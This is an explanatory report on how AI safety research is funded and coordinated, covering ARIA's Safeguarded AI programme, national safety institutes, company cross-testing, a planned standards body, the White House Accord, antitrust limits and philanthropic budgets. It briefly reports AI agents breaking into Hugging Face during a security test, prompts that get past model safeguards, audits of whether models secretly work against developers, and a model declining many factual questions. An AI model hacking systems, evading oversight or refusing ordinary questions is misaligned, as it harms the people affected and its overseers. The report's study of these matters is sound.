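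1. Engineers and AI models together write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of the harm, such as a blackout.
2. Developers train a controller for the grid that is simple enough to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of a blackout below *p*.
4. A small program, itself proven correct, checks the proof.

People can check a proof without trusting the AI that found it, because a wrong proof fails the check, and checking is much easier than finding a proof. But they still have to trust the mathematical model, since the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a type of storm or an operator who ignores an alarm. ARIA therefore also funds tools that help people inspect the models and the definitions of harm, and research by social scientists on who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

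The original programme had three parts, each meant to answer an objection. The "scaffolding" teams would show that people can write down what safety means in the real world, a machine-learning organisation would show that provably safe systems can compete with ordinary ones, and the applications teams would show that somebody would use them. Dalrymple first planned to recruit the applications teams last. After public criticism, he moved their call up to second so that the needs of grid operators and others could shape the tools from the start.

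He also hoped to change how governments saw the AI race. In his simplified model, whether rivals will agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers depends on how many years the research takes and what fraction of the value of unrestricted AI the restricted kind delivers in the meantime. He put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, at which nobody wants an agreement. He thought that at less than 15 years and more than 5%, the race would become a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate as long as it expects the others to. These thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and a successful demonstration on one electricity grid might not have shifted governments' perceptions that far.

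### How the plan changed

The largest single award, £18 million, was to go to the machine-learning organisation. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), restricted it to a non-profit based in Britain with its own board and "world-class cybersecurity", because the work might produce dangerous capabilities. Companies and universities could take part only through a separate non-profit. Applicants could use up to 40 pages to describe the organisation, including its legal structure and security, and up to 10 to answer technical questions. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA thus asked for model security and sound governance before the research began, and it had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing.

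ARIA never made the award. In an interview for its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that the funded organisation was supposed to develop anyway. With the deadline close, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

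In 2026, ARIA cancelled a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, but let the existing teams finish their first phase. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the plan's assumption that developers might not make dangerous models openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so it is much less useful when anyone can download a powerful model and run it without one. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director.

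The new plan, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026. Its aim is to make society more resilient, above all by helping AI agents write software with a proof that it is correct. It no longer relies on an early international agreement about gatekeepers. Ammann moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, into the mathematical tools. The programme is still due to end in 2027.

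Funding for applications now goes mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a "red team" will attack what they build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the red team's budget at £2–3 million. The first deadline was 1 July 2026. In early December, a year after cancelling the £18 million award following only a few conversations, ARIA had still not announced the winners. It said in *Safeguarded AI* that it would name them "in the coming months", and it was taking further applications on a rolling basis.

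Dalrymple's reason for dropping the £18 million award was sound if commercial models really do supply the missing abilities, since that sum is very little next to what frontier developers spend. But dropping it also meant losing a test of whether a highly secure non-profit could do frontier research at all. The new aim is also more modest. Proven software would make it harder for a human or AI attacker to break into a power station, but it would not make the attacker's own AI safe. Ammann lists it as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

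The tools could also speed up model development. ARIA plans to release them for free, and Dalrymple expects frontier developers to use them for training, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases. He calls this a win-win, since better models would make the tools more useful. It is also a clear example of what Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement.

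### Which method works better?

A director can make the parts of a programme fit together. Under the June 2025 timetable, ARIA's theorists were to deliver a full specification of a modelling language in September 2026, and programmers were to finish the software for it about a year later. The Alignment Project's 60 teams have no common design, so nobody could expect their work to fit together in this way. A director can also drop work that has become pointless, whereas an open fund normally has to wait for grants to run out or for a team to miss its milestones.

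The disadvantage is that projects resting on the same assumption tend to fail together. Frontier models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and ARIA dropped the machine-learning award and later the second applications call. By contrast, the Alignment Project's economists can succeed even if the Stanford team's training method turns out to be useless. Safeguarded AI funds competing approaches to some of its mathematics, so its projects are partly independent, though they all serve the same goal.

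Quick decisions by a few people also need outside scrutiny. *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* (Amin and Wichers) criticised ARIA for giving money to American companies and investors, one of which had set up its British subsidiary only the day before. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in Britain and that its contracts bring the benefits of foreign work back to the country. The article was about ARIA as a whole rather than Safeguarded AI, but that programme's director has the same freedom to make quick funding decisions.

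A government with enough money can use both open calls and director-led programmes, as Britain does. Dalrymple said that the institute does technical work that directly informs policy, while ARIA funds fundamental research that might produce results in three to ten years. An open call seems better for a problem that nobody knows how to approach, and a director seems better for a problem that has a plausible design but many parts to build. The open call therefore looks like the better choice for alignment, provided that it stays open.

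### What the grants have produced

Neither programme has many results yet. The Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026, and each team has to submit a final report only when its project ends. So far, the institute has mostly described what the teams intend to do.

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 and has produced more results. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified where a provably safe AI would be most useful. It is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but building an AI that can safely run a supply chain would take much more work.

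Ammann cites a theoretical paper from April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, both listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*. It concerns Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Such a function gives every state of the system a number that is lowest at the desired state. If the number always falls as the system moves, the system must head towards that state. A Lyapunov function for a whole electricity grid may be impossible to find directly, so Capucci and Myers study how to combine functions for its parts, where the proof for each part assumes that its neighbours behave within certain limits. The paper is probably a product of the programme, because its subject is close to what ARIA pays them to study, but this does not prove that ARIA's grant paid for it.

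### Other countries

National AI safety budgets are hard to compare because governments count different things as AI safety. Some of the money pays for research grants, and some for testing or enforcing the law.

In the United States, much of the public money for outside researchers comes through the National Science Foundation. In 2023 it began a $20 million programme on safe machine learning with the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving. More recent awards include $896,000 over three years for a University of Illinois project (Help Net Security, *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI*, 2026). The project will document the AI models and data that scientists use, and try out a new job, the "AI assurance engineer", at a national supercomputing centre. It deals with tampered or faulty AI in scientific research, so it overlaps only a little with alignment.

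Canada's approach is closer to Britain's. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the research organisation CIFAR runs a research programme within it. CIFAR also backs the Alignment Project. In early 2026, CIFAR announced C$1 million for a global AI safety initiative and over C$1 million for research on the social side of AI safety.

The European Union spends part of its money on outside expertise. In 2025 its AI Office, which has to enforce the AI Act, offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as cyber-attacks and loss of control. Singapore built its AI safety institute on a university centre that had received S$50 million in 2022, but that sum also covered research on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. Japan's institute, founded in 2024 inside a government technology agency, concentrates on testing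 methods and guidance. China launched its counterpart in 2025 as an association of existing universities and research bodies, so its budget is hard to separate from theirs.

Ten governments, including the US, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU but not China, formed an international network of safety institutes in November 2024. Its main joint work is running the same tests on the same models and comparing the results, which shows whether a difference comes from the model or from how a laboratory ran the test. In 2025 members tested models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. A safeguard that works in English can fail in another language, and few institutes have the staff to check ten languages alone. Members then tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private information and cyber-attacks.

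Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science work together much more than they fund research together. At the network's first meeting, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each chose its own projects. The network's current name, adopted in December 2025, describes its work more accurately than the old one. The Alignment Project's coalition has gone further than the network in sharing the funding of alignment research.

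## How do competing AI companies work together on safety?

Governments can compare test results and pool grant money fairly easily because their institutes don't compete for customers. AI companies do compete, so when two of them cooperate, each gives something up by sharing a research result, revealing an embarrassing flaw or accepting limits on when it can release a model.

### Principles, information and a small fund

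Shared principles are the least demanding form of cooperation. On 4 December 2026, King Charles hosted the launch of ten principles for AI, which people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had helped to develop. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), one is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Few companies would disagree, and the principles do not prescribe a system of regulation, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Before the Paris AI summit of 2025, more than 16 companies had made slightly more specific pledges to follow safety and security plans, but Anthropic argued at the time that governments still needed to enforce transparency about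 those plans.

Competing AI companies can exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Competitors have good reason to share news of outside threats. If criminals find a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards, they will probably try it on other models too, so a company that passes on the warning loses little and can expect similar warnings in return. Companies find it harder to share news of their own failures. Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell which kind of news the members exchange.

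The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research outside the companies and at first focused on better tests for dangerous capabilities. The fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Even if the four companies had paid all of it in equal shares, each would have given about $2.5 million, a third of what OpenAI later gave to the Alignment Project. A fund of this size can support some useful projects, but it does little to close the gap that the public-good argument predicts.

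### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help a simulated user with plainly harmful requests. It also reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up.

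All of these models are now out of date, but the exercise is still a good argument for having a rival developer run a second set of tests. A developer that worries most about false statements may train its model to decline whenever it is unsure, and the model will then score well on that developer's own tests. A rival that also cares about useful answers will notice that the model gives fewer of them.

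Felstead sees it as a weakness that the exercise covered only models already available to the public. A dangerous flaw in such a model may already have done harm. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release. That would catch flaws earlier, but it would also show each company what its rivals were about to sell.

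### A standards body that is still a plan

A common standards body would go further by writing rules for all its members. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination in September 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

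News reports differ on whether the body has launched, partly because some describe partnerships between the companies and others describe the planned body. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the partnerships had been active for several weeks. The body was still a plan in late September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

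The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The companies first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), but they are now going ahead without it, which weakens the comparison with FINRA. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. Without similar backing for the new body, an AI developer that disliked a rule could leave.

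In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute offers expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards but says it does not seek to mandate requirements. It hopes that good practice will later inform formal technical standards.

### Verification before agreement

The public call for coordination came in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Dario Amodei argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability scaling, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The essay proposes three steps:

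1. Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
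3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, of which China matters most.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Suppose that secretly breaking an agreement would earn a developer $1 billion, and that getting caught would cost it $4 billion in lost contracts and trust. Cheating would then be profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25%. Outsiders who see only finished models could easily miss a faster training run, but an evaluator who works beside the training staff would probably hear of it. Evaluators also help a developer that means to keep its word, because rivals who can see that it has slowed down have less reason to speed up.

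According to Amodei, the steps need not happen strictly in order. A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to do so immediately. It has since also delayed one of its own training runs. The same evaluators would be much less useful for the third step, because assessors in a Californian office learn nothing about a Chinese data centre. China would have to admit inspectors or accept some technical way of checking, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate research team to work on this problem.

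Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator is there because the company allows it. A developer that disliked the findings could restrict access or end the arrangement. Other companies would notice, though, and might become more suspicious than if the developer had never invited an evaluator.

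Fladgate reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly supported the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI in general. The other signatories were President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

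Each company promises four layers of checks. Its own controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, and stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team confirms the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them independently, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

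Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, allows that governments might later turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or single testing method, so the six companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The accord also does not limit capability scaling, so it covers part of Amodei's first step and very little of the second.

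The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day.

OpenAI had already moved on the third layer. In November it announced agreements with four independent assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

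| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |

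Depending on the task, the assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the engineers. This is far more access than an outside tester gets with a public model. OpenAI leaves longer embedded engagements for later, however, so the agreements do not provide the permanent presence that Amodei proposes. Goodfire's work is also closer to joint research than to an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings.

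### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from conspiring against their customers. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts apply it in two main ways. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, which means that good motives are no defence. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead applies this distinction to AI companies:

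| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, or share incident reports and test methods | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Exchange future prices or release dates | Risky, because it makes collusion easier even without a formal agreement |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal *per se*, as price fixing |
| Divide customers between them to avoid duplication | Illegal *per se*, as market allocation |
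| Agree to pause development together | Very risky, as a joint restriction of output |

So antitrust law most restricts the kind of cooperation that would slow the race most directly. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others pause similar work until someone has investigated and added safeguards. It describes four versions. In the first, each developer chooses for itself whether to pause, which carries little legal risk because there is no agreement to prosecute. In the second, the developers sign a contract with one another, which would carry considerable risk. The third replaces that contract with separate contracts between each developer and one shared auditor. Felstead thinks that this might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still hold back another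 company's products. In the fourth, a law requires the pause, and developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The difference between a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival can be small. OpenAI, for example, promises in its charter that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but helping would probably require the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement that removes a competitor from the market.

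Felstead considers most safety cooperation lawful already and thinks legal uncertainty does more damage than the law. Lehane seems to agree. He told reporters that collective safety outweighs the need for an exemption, and he compared AI to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. A company's lawyers may be more cautious, because federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses.

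The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research under a contract. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, which weighs the research's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.

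Another approach copies a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance about the risks of frontier models. A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would cover data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reports that this bill was said to be part of a defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of 2026. Both proposals would protect warnings better than pauses, because their wording covers companies sharing information or helping one another, but not pausing work.

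Regulators could act faster than Congress. Until December 2024, federal guidelines presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. A project involving every leading AI company would have failed that test because no comparable rivals would have been left outside it. Felstead therefore wants new guidelines with a specific safe harbour for AI safety. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan. Neither new guidelines nor the department's response would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

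### Do common rules protect the largest companies?

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, criticised the planned standards body, using the word "cartel". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers had already complained in August about a framework that the White House was discussing privately with the largest companies.

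Smaller companies have reason to worry even if the large ones are sincere. An audit costs roughly the same whether a company has many customers or few. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A standards body run by the market leaders might not notice that a rule was needlessly expensive, because they could easily afford it. Amodei's essay also says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes the plan easier for Anthropic's competitors to accept, but it is unlikely to reassure a company trying to catch up.

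The reply is that any useful agreement has to include the largest developers, because they train the most dangerous models. Felstead adds that companies could share safety research and still compete on their products. A limit on the pace of frontier development would also slow the leaders more than a company several months behind, which could use the time to catch up.

This reply works better for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Warnings about dangerous flaws do little to protect incumbents, especially if the Forum passes them on to developers outside its membership. Expensive audits could protect incumbents a great deal unless the rules apply only to models above a capability threshold. The standards body could lower this risk by giving smaller developers and independent experts enough votes to block a rule, and by accepting the federal oversight that its founders originally wanted.

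## Where does the money come from, and how fast can it be spent well?

Standards and audits depend on research, and most of the money for that research outside the AI companies now comes from philanthropies, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Governments give less, and the companies mostly contribute computing credits.

### What governments pay

The UK AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British sum probably covers several years, so the yearly gap is smaller, though still large.

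In October 2026 Britain announced about £600 million more for AI security, though that label fits only part of the package. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists items that add up to £621 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence, £120 million for the institute, and £206 million, a third of the total, for such things as a chip design academy, an investment fund for robotics and manufacturing, and regional mayors' AI projects. Only the institute's £120 million is clearly available for alignment research, and it also has to cover the institute's model testing.

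### Coefficient Giving and the other philanthropies

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run for several years. Redwood Research, for instance, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

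Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient usually looks for grantees itself, but some of its programmes are open to anyone. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), written for academics at Ohio State University, describes two that take applications all year. One pays for projects that build field capacity, and the other helps people move into AI safety careers.

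*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates what each philanthropy gives to AI safety and how many staff it has for this work. These are the main ones:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
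| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

With a few smaller funds included, the estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and its 2026 figure is right only if the second half of the year matches the first. Some grants are also counted twice, because one funder gave the money to another.

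These totals use a broad definition of "safety", but they leave out governments and whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They include policy work, training and the welfare of AI systems as well as technical research, and the OpenAI Foundation's row also covers pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The broad definition is part of the reason $1.8 billion is so much more than the $100 million a year that the Institute for Progress estimated for technical research on misuse and misalignment. The digest's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is also higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, perhaps because the digest adds up all the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, including grants for governance and policy.

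### Credits instead of cash

AI companies give outside researchers little cash. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is one of the larger gifts. But in October 2026, three companies offered British projects non-cash support worth up to about $520 million.

About half of that is for the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies' share is not cash, and that the government did not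 name a director, site or start date, or say what period its £100 million would cover. Earlier that month, Nvidia had pledged $250 million of compute for AI safety research in Britain.

So the lab does not have £300 million to spend. Credits can't pay salaries or equip a laboratory. Their face value is what a customer would pay, which is normally more than they cost the company. If serving £100 worth of credits costs £40, a gift of £100 million in credits costs the company £40 million, plus any sales it loses because its chips are busy. The value to the lab depends on what it would have bought anyway. If it had planned to spend £20 million on AI models, the first £20 million of credits is worth the same as cash, and the rest is worth only what the additional computing adds to the research.

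Access to a model can also be worth more than its price. A company may refuse to sell a model with dangerous biological knowledge to the public, and the lab could then get access only through the partnership, however much the government offered to pay.

### Fortunes made of AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become the largest funder. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this was equity in OpenAI or rights to more of it. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its assets. Because it is a public charity, it is exempt from the American requirement that private foundations distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion.

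The OpenAI Foundation gave only $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). But by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief on the same tax filing.

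Alignment research will get only part of this, because the foundation also pays for medical research, community projects and studies of how AI affects jobs. The relevant programme is "AI resilience", headed by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. His *Resilience in the age of AI* announced that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas, one of which is the safety of AI models. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, less than half of Redwood's latest grant. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for AI resilience and health together, but it set no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

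Anthropic's founders and staff are another potential source. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the founders gave 1% of that $112 billion to AI safety each year, they would roughly match what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But charities for global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive this money.

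Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026. But many cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes a scheme that let them donate shares but gave them little time to decide how much.

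A research organisation would be unwise to plan its budget around these pledges. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, and the pledges will be worth less if AI shares fall before the donors sell.

### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient's grant to the alignment non-profit Resolution shows how quickly a large sum can now be committed. Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant was confirmed six weeks after Resolution's first conversation with Coefficient.

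Coefficient divided the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much compute it needs. If recruitment fails, Coefficient can use a third of the money elsewhere. If Resolution has an even chance of meeting the conditions, the expected cost is $108 million plus half of $52 million, or $134 million.

A hiring condition can reward an organisation for filling posts even with weak researchers, so Coefficient will have to judge how good the new researchers are as well as count them. The need for compute is easier to verify, since Resolution can show what its experiments used. Resolution plans to buy access to AI models to help with mathematical reasoning and to run small and medium experiments, but no large training runs. Salaries will be well above what universities and non-profits normally pay, though Resolution won't match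 the equity that frontier developers offer.

The base includes a small budget that Resolution can regrant to outside alignment researchers and to shared services it relies on. Its staff may know of good small projects that a large funder would miss. Regranting also gives Resolution some power over other grantees, including groups that compete with it for researchers.

Resolution's grant of $160 million, about £120 million at October's exchange rate, is more than four times the £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute has for the whole Alignment Project. It could have paid for about 265 grants of the project's average size. It is also 16 times what the American government's AI safety institute will receive in 2026.

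A mistake therefore costs more. If one Alignment Project team fails, the fund loses around £450,000 and the other 59 teams carry on. If Resolution's leaders prove to be poor managers, the whole base could be at risk. In return, Resolution can offer long-term jobs, a large compute budget and daily contact between specialists, which a £450,000 grant can't buy. Coefficient can also reduce the risk by watching closely in the first year, when Resolution will have spent only part of the money.

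### What limits useful spending?

In aid economics, a country's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend before extra money stops producing useful results. A rough calculation suggests that AI safety might be close to its own limit. The *AI safety field growth analysis* counted about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. If each costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $1.8 billion could employ 6,000 for a year. The real gap is smaller because some grants cover several years and some of the money goes to compute or pandemic defences, but a field can hardly grow fivefold in a year.

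Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, but its grantees plan to expand fast. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit that raised over $30 million in 2025, planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). These plans could not all succeed if the organisations only recruited from one another.

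Higher pay helps only if it brings in new people. Suppose 100 researchers can do a certain kind of work and nobody else can learn it within a year. If funders double the budget, salaries may double while the amount of research stays the same. But researchers at AI companies have many of the same skills. A non-profit that hires one of them away from making models more capable adds to safety research without taking anyone from another safety group. This is a good argument for Resolution's salaries, though the company shares it can't match may keep those researchers where they are.

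Training programmes produce newcomers much faster than they produce senior researchers. FAR.AI wants to take more than 20 fellows a year, and each will need an experienced supervisor. If 100 senior researchers can each supervise four newcomers, the field can train 400 at once. More scholarships won't raise that number until some of the 400 are ready to supervise others, which may take several years. The number of fellows is a poor measure of how many people could lead a new research team.

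Managers are probably scarce as well. The average technical safety organisation had about nine staff in 2025, so few people in the field have run one with 50 or 100. Coefficient has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders for ambitious new organisations, and it sees staff at frontier AI companies as especially promising candidates.

Funders' own capacity can limit how fast money is spent well. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it achieves. By the digest's estimates, each of its 70 AI safety staff will handle about $14 million in 2026, and each of the OpenAI Foundation's two will handle $125 million. Funders can make larger grants, since a $20 million grant doesn't take 20 times as long to investigate as a $1 million one. They can also let more people decide. With one member of staff, the online platform Manifund made 234 AI safety grants in 2025, slightly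 more than Coefficient's 226, by letting independent regrantors choose. However, its grants averaged only about $26,000.

A group with money can rent chips much sooner than it can train an experienced supervisor, at least for experiments that do not need a frontier developer's own models. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets.

Unlike the evidence on people, the evidence on ideas suggests that there are more good ones than funders support. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants, and grants of average size for all 41 would have cost about £18 million. This is better evidence than the project's overall acceptance rate of about one in 13, because a well-publicised fund also attracts weak applications. OpenAI's late contribution paid for extra projects, so at least some good ones were short of money rather than people. Coefficient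 also expects to keep rejecting good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

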